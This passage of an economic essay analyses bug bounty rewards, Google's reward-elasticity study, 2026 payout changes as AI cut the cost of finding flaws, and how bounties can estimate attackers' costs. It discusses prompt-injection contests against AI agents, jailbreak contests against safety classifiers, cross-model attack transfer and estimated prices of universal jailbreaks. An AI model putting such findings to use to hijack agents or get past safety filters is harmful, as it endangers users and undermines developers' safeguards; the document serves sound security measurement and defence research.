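The rise in valuable findings remained after that check. For Google's most sensitive products, the study's figures imply six flaws in the eighteen months before the increase and twenty in the six months after it, or 3 more a month. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional, which the team calls high-merit, rose from 1.50 a month to 4.67, or to 5.67 based on the study's figure for their share of all flaws. The share of flaws in Google's ordinary products fell by about half, so some researchers seem to have moved to more sensitive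 targets.

They did so even though some rewards rose proportionally more in the ordinary products. The reward for cross-site scripting there more than tripled, to $10,000. In the most sensitive products it rose from $7,500 to $20,000, a smaller proportional increase but a larger one in dollars, which presumably matters more to researchers deciding where to spend their time.

### Elasticity

Economists measure this kind of response by its elasticity, the percentage change in the number of findings divided by the percentage change in the reward. For all flaws in the main program, the number per month rose by 36.6% while the average payout rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, which gives an elasticity of 0.21. At that rate, doubling payouts would bring about 21% more flaws.

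The table gives this estimate and the three that Wang and colleagues made for valuable flaws. The ranges come from a rough calculation based on the number of flaws in each period.

| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| In the most sensitive products | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.4 to 19 |
| Rated high or critical | about 10 | about 16 | 0.24 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
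| High-merit reports | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 | 0.5 to 2.7 |

The calculation assumes that researchers find flaws independently, and it ignores uncertainty about the average payout. Wang and colleagues resampled their data 500 times and got a wider interval for all flaws, from 0.09 to 0.45, so the other ranges in the table are probably too narrow as well.

Even so, they allow very different conclusions. Doubling the reward for flaws in the most sensitive products might bring about three times as many findings or about twenty times as many. The estimate rests on only six flaws found before the increase. With four, it would have been about 11, and with eight, about 5. For high-merit reports, the range includes 1, where findings grow exactly as fast as pay, so it is unclear whether Google got more than proportional value from its money. The evidence that valuable findings rose is much stronger than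 the evidence for how much they respond to pay.

The elasticity also depends on how the increase in rewards is measured. The estimate of 7.24 implies that the average payout for the most sensitive products rose by about 124%, but the top posted reward rose by 222%. Using the posted figure would lower the elasticity to about 4.

Average payouts are a poor guide to a company's reward policy because they can rise simply when people report more serious flaws. In the two comparison programs, the average payout rose by 76% although the posted rewards had hardly changed. The average can also be far below the posted maximum. Before July 2024, flaws rated high or critical in the main program earned $2,292 on average, about 7% of the $31,337 maximum. A researcher deciding whether to start a search would have had little reason to count on the top reward.

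Earlier work on HackerOne found that higher rewards had a similarly weak effect on reports in general. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used more than 3,800 monthly records of bounty programs and, as Oyama and colleagues summarize it, concluded that researchers work mainly for reasons other than money. Sridhar's earlier *Hacking for Good* put the median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, close to Google's 0.21. Both figures combine rare, valuable flaws with the rest, and the Google data suggest that money matters most for the rare, valuable ones.

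### Who responds to the money

The number of first-time reporters to Google's main program barely changed after the increase. Most newcomers never find a flaw that Google accepts. But a small group who arrived after July 2024 found more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and the most productive of them had not come from other Google programs. Existing participants also accounted for a larger share of the flaws found in sensitive products and of the high-merit reports than before.

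Wang and colleagues think this fits their distinction between professional researchers, who rely on bounties for income, and incidental ones. Professionals may always have been able to find the valuable flaws but not been paid enough for the extra work until the new rewards. The newcomers may have been more skilled than their predecessors, willing to work harder for more money, or both. Some may have left other companies' programs. The team had no data to separate these explanations.

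If Google did attract people from elsewhere, other companies' products may have received less attention. Sridhar's earlier study found that new bounty programs reduce the number of reports to existing ones. For judging Google's products, however, it matters only that more skilled people were searching.

This distinction affects how to interpret a single payout. Suppose someone using Gmail notices that a link opens a stranger's file, spends two hours writing a report and receives $5,000. A professional who spent two months on failed searches before finding an equally harmful flaw might receive the same sum. The first payout is almost no help in estimating the cost of a deliberate search, while the second is some help if the estimate includes the failed searches. OpenAI's $250 awards for hijacks could have gone to either kind of researcher.

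Because most participants are incidental, a program's average payout is a poor measure of what an attack costs. The reward at which professionals start or stop searching is more informative. Google's increase suggests that some professionals needed more than the old reward, but no more than the new one, to make searching its most sensitive products worthwhile. That range can't be converted into a dollar cost, because nobody knows what chance of success they expected.

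Reducing rewards may also drive professionals away. Oyama and colleagues report that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, acknowledged that even a reduced reward would deter some highly skilled researchers.

A fixed reward may also bring in fewer valuable findings over time. Findings in Google's most sensitive products and high-merit reports both seemed to taper off later in 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest the remaining flaws may have become harder to find, as Schechter would expect. But by then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools had spread, so the team does not claim to know the cause.

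### Evidence from AI programs

The direction of the result probably carries over to prompt injection, since people who look for hijacks also choose where to spend their time. The size of the response may not carry over, because the study covers conventional flaws, which a company can usually fix for good, and its main data end before AI tools changed how people find flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, up from 344 the year before, after it widened its scope and AI tools drove up the number of reports. An analyst who looked only at rewards could easily attribute that rise to them.

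No AI developer seems to have published a comparable study. The closest example of a reward change in an AI program is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous answers about weapons. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

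At $100 an hour, the lowest rate Pesoli and colleagues use for experts, that labor would have cost at least $300,000, twenty times the reward. Participants spent about 16 hours each on average, which might be a reasonable gamble for a chance at $15,000, but the group could not have recovered its costs. An unclaimed reward can therefore be far smaller than the value of the labor spent trying to break a system.

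On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons and no prize. Two days later it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single jailbreak. Four participants passed, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000, more than it had promised.

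The sequence fits the idea that money drew better work, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the task took several days. Anthropic published a total of about 3,700 hours without separating the time before and after the announcement, and it ran no demo without prizes for comparison. The participants were also attempting jailbreaks rather than hijacking agents, and an automatic grader told them whether an answer counted, feedback that someone hijacking a stranger's agent usually lacks.

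Prompt injection contests provide more data, but their rewards do not vary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. That is under $5 per success, which mainly reflects the size of the pool the organizers chose. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and participants did not know which model they were attacking.

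As in Google's program, a few people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. In four groups, every attack came from one person. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A bigger prize might do more by attracting one more person of that ability than by attracting a hundred beginners.

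Successes also rose in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. This may be partly because the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack could count again. A larger prize that drew more attempts would probably have produced many more successes too, though not necessarily better ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with a $171,800 pool, but that contest used different scenarios and also allowed attacks typed directly into the chat, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of prize money.

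Google's AI payouts have risen much faster than its conventional ones did. It paid $55,000 for about 150 AI reports in 2024, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. In 2025 it paid $890,000 for AI flaws, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. The dedicated AI program, which opened only in October, accounted for $350,000 of the 2025 total.

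The new reward table can't explain most of the increase, because the Tokyo event paid more than $400,000 six months before the table existed. The totals also don't show how many flaws researchers found, which is needed to calculate an elasticity. Google had also opened more AI products to testing. Wang and colleagues note that these products supplied most of the extra high-merit findings in their comparison programs in 2025, so new targets can also raise the number of good reports.

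Better evidence may come from the contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that the prompt-injection contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection, which developed Beam, and other AI companies are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty with large prizes for hijacking agents as companies deploy them. If the organizers offered different prizes for hijacking equally well-defended agents and published how many hours people spent on each, they could calculate an elasticity for hijacks.

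## How payouts changed in 2026 as AI made flaws cheaper to find

In 2026, AI models made it much cheaper to search software for conventional flaws, while the companies that buy reports stayed the same. This comes close to an experiment on whether payouts follow the cost of finding flaws or the buyer's policy. If they follow cost, rewards should fall for flaws that AI finds easily and hold steady for the rest. If they follow policy, rewards should change when the buyer's needs change, and may rise even as searching gets cheaper.

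### What a confirmed flaw costs

Cheaper searching doesn't make a confirmed flaw cheaper by the same amount, because somebody has to check what the model produces. Pesoli and colleagues put this in a formula:

cost per confirmed flaw = (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*)

Here *G* is the cost of generating candidate reports, *V* is the cost of checking them, *N* is the number of candidates and *s* is the share that are real. Checking includes reproducing each problem and removing duplicates.

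In Anthropic's Firefox search, *N* was 112 and Mozilla accepted 22, so *s* was about 20%. Anthropic didn't publish what the search cost. For illustration, Pesoli and colleagues assume that generation costs $5,000 to $20,000 and that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check each report. If generation cost $20,000 and each check took one hour at $150, checking would have cost $16,800, for a total of $36,800, or about $1,670 per confirmed flaw.

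If generation costs fall by 90% and checking costs stay the same, the total falls by just under half, to $18,800, or about $855 per confirmed flaw. Checking then makes up 89% of the total.

Even this assumes the candidates are as good as before. When a report costs almost nothing to generate, people also submit weak ones, and *s* falls. In this example, once fewer than about 10% of candidates are real, a confirmed flaw costs more than it did before generation got cheaper.

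Under a bounty program, the searcher pays to produce reports, but the company pays for much of the checking. At $150 a check, a company that gets one real flaw in every five reports spends $750 on checking per real flaw. If only one in fifty is real, it spends $7,500, which is more than most rewards. A company might therefore cut its reward because flaws are easier to find, or because each real one now costs more to identify.

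### Spring: Chrome rewards fall and Android rewards rise

SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* gives the figures for two programs that Google changed in spring 2026. In Chrome, the base reward for a memory safety flaw, the kind in the photo-app example, became $500, with multipliers for how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Researchers pointed out that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their old size. After a surge of AI-driven submissions, Google also began to phase out bonuses it had introduced the year before for particularly powerful flaws.

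Google raised the top reward in its Android program from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack on the Titan M security chip in its Pixel phones that needs no action by the owner and gives lasting access. The reward for the same attack without lasting access rose from $500,000 to $750,000, and the reward for stealing data from the phone's secure hardware rose from $250,000 to $375,000. Google said it was concentrating on flaws with the greatest effect on users and on types that AI tools have more trouble finding.

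This is roughly what the cost view predicts, and Google cited the difficulty for AI as a reason. It had also kept making its products harder to attack with full exploit chains, according to a statement in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. But all three Android rewards rose by exactly half. Three different attacks are unlikely to have become harder by the same proportion, so Google probably applied one multiplier to the old reward table.

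The clearest link between payouts and cost is that Google stopped paying for detailed reports. In 2024, a third of its largest possible reward was for an exceptional report. By 2026, it considered long, detailed write-ups effortless to produce with AI, and wanted Chrome reports to be short, with little more than a reproducer (a file or script that triggers the flaw). But Google also said that its own tools could now explain flaws and suggest fixes. Its Android program strongly encouraged researchers to propose a patch. AI makes patches easier to write for both products, so the programs differ because of what each team needs.

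Pesoli and colleagues expect reward programs to pay less for unproven suspicions and more for evidence that saves the company work, such as a reliable reproduction or a suggested patch. Chrome's new rules match the first prediction but only part of the second, because Google's own tools had taken over some of that work.

Lowering rewards is a poor defense against bad reports. Suppose someone uses a model to send reports at $2 each, and one in fifty earns a reward. They break even at a reward of $100. A professional who spends $1,500 on a search with an even chance of success needs $3,000 to break even. If the company cuts the reward from $5,000 to $500, the professional leaves, but the automated reports are still profitable. Requiring a reproducer works better because unchecked guesses then earn nothing.

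Google nevertheless expected its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. When the supply of flaws grows, an economist would expect the price of each flaw to fall and the total paid to rise, so the forecast doesn't count against the cost view.

### Summer: programs limit who can report

Some programs responded to the extra reports without changing their payouts. By the time of Google's spring changes, the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, had stopped accepting new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, SecurityWeek reported. In July, GitHub split its program into public and private parts after a flood of AI-generated reports. The split lets GitHub reserve staff time for researchers it already trusts.

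Google also did more of the searching itself. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026), a late-July post from the Chrome security team, describes using Gemini models to automate finding, triaging and patching flaws. The effect shows in Chrome's August release notes, where Google (2026) lists several critical flaws it found itself. Outside researchers received $1,000 for one high-severity flaw and $500 for another. These payouts are back at the level Allodi recorded for Chrome years earlier.

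A company that can find a flaw itself has no reason to pay an outsider much more than its own search would cost. The cost view could therefore also explain the lower reward indirectly, through a fall in the buyer's own costs, whatever the outsider spent. A researcher without access to Google's tools and computers could then face a reward that no longer covers the cost of an ordinary search.

In August, by contrast, Microsoft reported a record $20 million in payouts for the year to June, an average of about $35,600 for each of its 562 researchers. But the program's scope had also widened, so the record doesn't show that Microsoft paid more for the same flaw.

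### A $250,000 chain with a known bill

XBOW earned $250,000 for a Chrome exploit chain, and details of much of the work are public. According to XBOW's own account, *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), the work ran from August 2 to 7. The chain combined three flaws, one each in Chrome's JavaScript engine, image decoder and crash handler. Loading a web page was enough to start a program on the victim's computer, outside the browser's protections.

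XBOW's researchers divided the work into parallel campaigns with narrow goals, such as escaping one layer of protection. AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the source code, tested ideas and built parts of the exploit. People chose the targets, challenged the results, decided which parts to combine and prepared backup routes. XBOW later calculated from its logs that the six days had used about $40,000 of model time.

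That figure leaves out labor, and XBOW's accounts differ on how many people took part. XBOW credits one researcher in the Chinese text of its press release, 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), while Dolan-Gavitt writes of "researchers". At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues use, one person working six eight-hour days would cost $4,800 to $12,000, and four people working twelve-hour days over the same six days would cost $28,800 to $72,000. Adding labor brings the total to between about $45,000 and $112,000, less than half the award.

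Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a chain like this took a four-person team six to nine months. At 160 hours a month each, that is $384,000 to $1.44 million of labor. At any given hourly rate, the cost has fallen at least fivefold.

The reward didn't fall with the cost. Google kept the maximum for a full Chrome chain at $250,000 when it cut the smaller rewards in spring. XBOW's award was not a record, although some headlines called it one. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that Google paid the same sum in 2025 to a researcher known as Micky, whose exploit escaped Chrome's sandbox and worked 70–80% of the time. If XBOW's estimates are right, $250,000 was once less than the cost of a chain and is now at least twice that cost.

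The true cost may have been higher. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it benefits from describing the work as fast and cheap. Its first submission had taken two months, and the team presumably applied what it learned to the second. If two people worked on the first submission full time, their labor would add $64,000 to $160,000, excluding model charges. The two attempts together could then have cost $109,000 to $272,000, and at the upper end the award would not have covered them.

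XBOW may not have needed the award to cover its costs. It gained prominent advertising for its product, and said it would use the money to provide security work for nongovernmental organizations. In the entry condition, *b* (the value of benefits other than the reward) was large.

A defender of the cost view would expect the price to adjust once other teams learn that a chain that costs $100,000 pays $250,000. Google may already have capped its spending. According to *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026), a Brazilian news report from Jornal 24 Horas, the 2026 rules allow at most four awards of this size a year. If so, Google would spend at most $1 million a year on them, and a fifth chain would earn less than the first four even if it took as much work.

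Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome flaws that took a security team three months of part-time work, most of it done with Gemini, Claude and Codex. In 2026, Google paid $117,000 in total for the chain, less than half of XBOW's award for one that took six days. Calif's chain reached the process that handles graphics, while XBOW's ran a program outside the sandbox, so the payouts follow what each chain achieved better than how long it took.

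Even a published cost can mislead if it covers only part of the work. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists bounties for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine beside what a model spent on demonstrating each one. For one flaw, the bounty was $55,000, more than 12,000 times the model's bill of $4.39. But the flaws had already earned bounties, so somebody had already found them. Pesoli and colleagues warn against this comparison because a model that starts from a known flaw skips the search, including all the runs that find nothing.

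### Autumn: a pause, a reversal and a large increase

Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, October 6, 2026). Automated submissions had risen sharply, and Google said many were invalid. The company had complained about AI-generated reports of trivial or imaginary flaws as early as March.

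The program paid just over $327,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, which is about 2% of everything Google paid researchers that year. Stopping it saves Google very little reward money, but it does save the time staff spend checking reports. If staff can check 100 reports a week and 400 arrive, the backlog grows by 300 every week, whatever the company pays for the real ones.

A week later, Google reversed part of its Chrome cuts. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* that the base reward for memory corruption rose from $500 to $2,000. Google now pays up to $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker control what Chrome writes to memory, and $4,000 for crashes in Chrome's more sensitive processes. It added a $2,000 reward for medium-severity flaws unrelated to memory. It also restored a $2,000 bonus for people who build new fuzzers, tools that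 feed a program malformed input until something breaks.

A reward that Google cut to a tenth of its old level and then quadrupled would still be 60% below that level. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the new reward table as focused on complex memory flaws.

Finding flaws hadn't become harder since spring, so difficulty alone can't explain the increase. Google said it wanted to encourage specialized fuzzers and research beyond memory flaws, but Gangwar's article gives no reason for reversing the cuts. The most likely explanation is that $500 was too little to keep good researchers. The 2024 increase had raised the number of the most valuable findings more than the number of findings overall, so a cut would probably reduce the most valuable ones first. Google hasn't published the number of serious reports before and after the cut, which would settle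 the question.

The new rates also apply to reports submitted after April 30 that were still waiting for evaluation. Some researchers may therefore have waited more than five months for an answer, which suggests that Google was short of staff to check Chrome reports as well.

A customer who used the base reward to measure Chrome's security would have badly misjudged it. Schechter's reasoning would imply that Chrome became about four times as expensive to attack within six months, because the reward quadrupled. But XBOW built its full chain in less than a week, in the middle of that period.

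In November, OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical conventional flaws, with a maximum of $172,000 including bonuses. Under a simple version of the cost view, these rewards should have fallen, because AI was making such flaws cheaper to find.

### Four causes

The table sorts the year's changes by their most likely cause. Google and GitHub explained most of their changes. The causes listed for the October and November increases are inferences.

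| Change in 2026 | Most likely cause | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Google cuts ordinary Chrome rewards | Cheaper finding, and too many reports | Cost, in part |
| Google raises top Android rewards by half | Flaws that AI finds less easily, and harm to users | Both |
| Google leaves the full Chrome chain at $250,000 | Google's choice, while the cost fell | Policy |
| Internet Bug Bounty and Google's open-source program stop taking reports | Poor reports and too few people to check them | Policy |
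| GitHub splits its program | Poor reports | Policy |
| Microsoft pays a record total | Wider scope and more reports | Neither |
| Google restores part of the Chrome rewards | Competition for good researchers | Cost, as a lower limit |
| OpenAI quadruples its typical rewards | Competition for researchers, or greater possible harm | Policy |

Poor reports and limited staff are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Poor reports lower *s* in the formula, and a company can raise it again by demanding proof. A staff shortage would remain even if every report were genuine, because someone still has to fix each flaw and release the update. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security flaws in April 2026 alone, 271 of which Anthropic's Mythos model had found for a single release, according to Pesoli and colleagues. They expect fixing flaws and releasing updates to become the main bottleneck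 as finding flaws gets cheaper. A company short of staff could sensibly pay less for a flaw that is no easier to find than before, because it can't act on the report any sooner.

Competition for researchers works against such cuts. AI tools let the same person search Chrome one week and ChatGPT the next, so a skilled researcher can easily move to whichever company pays more. OpenAI's increase came a month after Google's, though there is no evidence that one prompted the other. When companies compete for the same people, rewards have to match what those people could earn elsewhere, and that amount can rise even as finding a flaw takes fewer hours.

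The model of Gal-Or and colleagues offers another explanation for increases. In the earlier example, making searching 10% cheaper for researchers and criminals alike raises the best reward from $10,000 to $12,000. Each extra dollar of reward then buys more searching by researchers, which the company needs because criminals are searching harder too. Oyama and colleagues found that the cost of triage pushes rewards down. When flaws become cheaper to find, a company with a long backlog might therefore cut its rewards, while one with spare staff might raise them.

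This would explain Google's spring cut and OpenAI's November increase, but it would explain the opposite changes equally well. To test it, outsiders would need each company's triage costs and its estimate of what a break-in would cost, and neither company publishes these figures.

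## Estimating an attacker's cost from a bounty

Companies set rewards for their own reasons, but a reward can still be evidence about attackers' costs. If skilled people know about a $20,000 offer for hijacking an assistant and nobody claims it, a hijack probably isn't cheap for them. If somebody does, at least one person probably expected the reward to be worth the work. On this third view, an unclaimed reward gives a lower limit on an attacker's cost, and a claimed one gives an upper limit. Schechter designed the rising reward to bring the two limits together. Most companies offer fixed rewards, so an attacker's cost can be far from the reward.

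### When nobody claims the reward

Every number in this example is invented. A researcher is considering searching for a way to hijack an email assistant. The search would take 80 hours at $100 an hour and use $500 of model time, so its expected cost, *c*, is $8,500. The search has a 60% chance of producing a working hijack. Half of all working hijacks are duplicates, because another researcher or the company's own staff found them first, and the company accepts two-thirds of the rest. The researcher's chance of collecting the reward, *p*, is therefore 20%.

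If credit is worth nothing to the researcher, the reward must reach $8,500 / 0.2 = $42,500 to make the search worthwhile. The company offers $20,000, which is worth $4,000 on average to someone with a 20% chance of collecting it, so the researcher doesn't start and the reward goes unclaimed.

A criminal with the same skills also spends $8,500 per search, but doesn't need anyone to accept the result. With a 60% chance of success, the criminal pays about $14,200 on average per working hijack. The company can truthfully announce that nobody has claimed its $20,000 bounty, even though a hijack costs a criminal almost $6,000 less.

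The unclaimed reward still gives a lower limit, but a smaller one. If researchers with these costs decline to search, *c* must be greater than *pR* + *b*, where *R* is the reward and *b* is the expected value of credit and other benefits. A criminal who succeeds with probability *q* pays *c*/*q* per hijack on average, so the criminal's cost must be more than

(*pR* + *b*) / *q*

In the example, this comes to $4,000 / 0.6, or about $6,700, which is a third of the reward because only one working hijack in three would earn it. When credit doesn't matter, a reader can therefore estimate the lower limit by multiplying the unclaimed reward by the share of working hijacks that the company would pay for.

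An unclaimed bounty helps estimate an attacker's cost only if suitable people considered the offer and turned it down because it paid too little. Wang and colleagues found that high-value reports rose after Google raised its rewards, which suggests that some researchers do weigh pay against effort. Private programs are harder to interpret. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a company does best by inviting fewer expert researchers than the number of criminals it expects. Even if ten invited researchers find nothing, one of fifty criminals may know a cheaper method.

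An unclaimed reward is better evidence when people have tried and failed to win it, and then the hours they spent matter more than the size of the reward. In Anthropic's first jailbreak contest, participants spent more than 3,000 hours without earning the top reward of $15,000. If every hour had the same chance of success and a jailbreak took 1,000 hours on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours. A reasonable lower limit on the average is therefore 1,000 hours, or $100,000 at $100 an hour, nearly seven times the reward. The assumption is crude, since an expert is more likely to succeed in an hour than a beginner, but the estimate does not depend on the size of the reward Anthropic chose.

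### When somebody claims it

If a researcher does claim the $20,000, and the chances of success are the same as before, the calculation gives an upper limit on cost. A researcher who searched only for the money, with a 20% chance of collecting it, must have expected to spend at most $4,000. By the same formula, a criminal with the same abilities would pay at most $6,700 per hijack.

Credit for the discovery can raise this upper limit. If it was worth $3,000 on average, the researcher might have been willing to spend $7,000 on the search, which would bring the limit to about $11,700. For a company like XBOW, which gained advertising from its Chrome exploit, such benefits may be worth more than the reward.

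The formula also needs the reward the researcher expected at the start, which may differ from what the company paid. Anthropic paid $100 for the hijack of its coding tool, but the researcher probably didn't set out to earn $100. If a researcher in that position saw an even chance of earning $3,000 and valued the publicity and the enjoyment of the work at $2,000, it would have been reasonable to put in up to $3,500 worth of work. A $100 payout is consistent with that much work or with a single afternoon's, so it is almost no evidence of how much work the hijack took.

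Schechter's upper limit also assumes that the finder would sell to a criminal for the same sum. Some researchers would refuse at any price, and others would want extra money for the legal risk. The criminal must then do the work or find a less scrupulous expert, and either could cost more.

### How a program's rules move the estimate

The table changes one thing at a time in the invented example. The middle column shows the smallest reward that would persuade the researcher to search.

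| Change to the example | Reward needed | Criminal's cost per hijack |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $42,500 | $14,200 |
| The company also pays for duplicates | $21,250 | $14,200 |
| The criminal can use a hijack that works 5% of the time and takes 20 hours to find | $42,500 | $4,200 |
| The criminal can use a method that the program bans and that takes 40 hours | $42,500 | $7,500 |
| Credit is worth $4,000 per search | $22,500 | $14,200 |
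| The criminal can't see the agent's replies and needs 200 hours | $42,500 | $34,200 |

A rule that a hijack must work half the time, like OpenAI's, can make the researcher's task harder than the criminal's. In that case, an unclaimed reward overstates the cost of an attack. A claimed reward still sets an upper limit on that cost, because a hijack that works half the time is useful to a criminal too, although a cheaper and less reliable one may exist.

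Rejecting duplicate reports lowers a researcher's chance of being paid but doesn't affect a criminal's chance of success. The more reports a company rejects as duplicates, the weaker an unclaimed reward is as evidence that an attack is expensive. A claimed reward becomes stronger evidence that the attack is cheap, because a researcher who accepted poor odds of being first must have expected to spend little.

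Bans on methods have a similar effect to the 50% rule. For example, OpenAI requires anyone testing the risks of MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to follow the terms of service of any third parties involved. A criminal can ignore those terms, so an unclaimed reward overstates the criminal's cost if the cheapest attack breaks them.

The last row works in the other direction, because a success in a contest like the one Dziemian and colleagues describe may cost less than the same success against a real victim. Participants in that prompt injection contest could read the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and saw its response. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually has none of this information.

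### A checklist for claims about bounties

A developer may advertise an unclaimed reward as proof that its agent is safe, and a critic may cite a small payout as proof that an agent is easy to hijack. These questions help readers judge either claim.

1. Did anyone search? An unclaimed reward means little without the number of participants, attempts or hours.
2. What share of working hijacks would have earned the reward? If the developer doesn't publish its rejections, try several values. At one in ten, an unclaimed $20,000 reward supports a lower limit of only $2,000.
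3. What did a hijack have to achieve, how often did it have to work, and which methods did the rules forbid?
4. Which version did people test? If the developer has since changed the model, its filters or its tools, the result may no longer apply.
5. What did the finder expect to gain? For a small payout, look for the maximum reward on offer at the time and for any benefit from publicity.
6. Could an attacker reuse a hijack built for another agent? In the contest, 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Someone who already has such an attack may be able to hijack a weaker agent for almost nothing.
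7. How many victims can one hijack reach? A $14,200 hijack that works on 1,000 inboxes costs about $14 per inbox.
8. Does the attacker need a hijack at all? An expensive hijack doesn't make an account safe if its password is for sale.

If the answers to the first four are missing, the bounty can't support a dollar figure in either direction.

### A bounty that would measure cost

A bounty meant to measure an attacker's cost would differ from today's programs. An independent organizer would first freeze one version of the agent, including its model, instructions, filters and tools. OpenAI's private campaign for biology jailbreaks already does part of this. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it covers only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex and lasts about three months.

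The organizer would pay the same amount for any successful hijack, whatever harm a real one could do, so the company's estimate of harm wouldn't affect the price. Success could mean making the agent send a particular phrase to a test address, which a program can check without a panel of judges.

If a bounty program checks carelessly whether attacks succeeded, it pays for failures and makes an agent look cheaper to hijack than it is. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, examined a standard test that counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer. The test wrongly counted 67 of 1,024 answers as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate". The paper avoided these errors by requiring nine separate judgments from language models to agree.

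Bounties should also offer separate rewards for different levels of reliability, such as one for a hijack that works half the time and another for a hijack that works 5% of the time. The difference between the two prices would show how much a reliability rule matters.

Each reward would start low and rise until someone claimed it, but it is hard to choose how fast. If a search takes two weeks and the reward rises by $500 a day, it grows by $7,000 during the search, so a claim gives the cost only to within about $7,000. At $100 a day, the uncertainty falls to $1,400, but the reward takes 190 days to rise from $1,000 to $20,000, and by then the developer may have replaced the agent. Raising the reward by 5% a day is a reasonable compromise. It would go from $1,000 to $20,000 in about 61 days and double every two weeks, so a claim would give the cost to within roughly a factor of two at any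 level.

After a claim, the reward would return to its starting level, but the agent would not be repaired. If searchers claimed the reward for the first hijack at $15,000 and for the second at $1,500, they probably adapted what they had learned easily. An attacker who wants lasting access would care more about the second figure, because it is closer to the cost of replacing a hijack that stops working.

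Finally, the organizer would publish every attempt, the time spent on it and every claim, but not the wording of the attacks. The forum post asks developers to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with reasons. Those reasons would help outsiders estimate *p*, and the time spent would give a limit even if nobody claimed the reward.

### Proposals and trials

Lie and Satyanarayanan proposed much of this design earlier, in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*. They suggested that a trusted organization should run public challenges for security products, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods. The organization would first audit a product itself. If the product passed, the public would try to break it under a stated scenario, within a stated period and for a stated reward. A product that survived would receive a certificate listing the scenario, period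 and reward, with an expiry date.

They were responding to the security experts Bruce Schneier and Eugene Spafford, who had criticized hacking contests as unfair. The two objected that companies wrote inconsistent rules for their own contests and that the prizes were usually too small to attract skilled people. A single organizer with similar rules for similar products would fix the inconsistency. Prize size is a harder problem for prompt injection, where the top rewards are still modest.

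The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran is a partial trial for AI agents, because it published attempts and successes for each model but did not raise its $40,000 prize pool. Participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt took three minutes at $100 an hour (an invented rate), a success would cost about $1,000 against Claude and $60 against Gemini. These prices would be for attacks that worked once, and many successful attacks failed when the organizers reran them on the same models.

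Other researchers estimate attack costs without offering a prize. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the harmful questions in a field. It multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to test each candidate jailbreak and the number of candidates an attacker would try. The calculation assumes that the attacker tries each candidate on eight questions, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and runs the full test of 103 attempts only on the rest.

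In July 2026, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons questions cost about $102 to find for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues reported a lower limit of $14,200 for each, which matches the invented criminal's cost only by coincidence. The tests also found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini on biology, so the lower limit there was $14,200 too. As with an unclaimed bounty, this limit depends on how much searching people did, and the true cost could be far higher.

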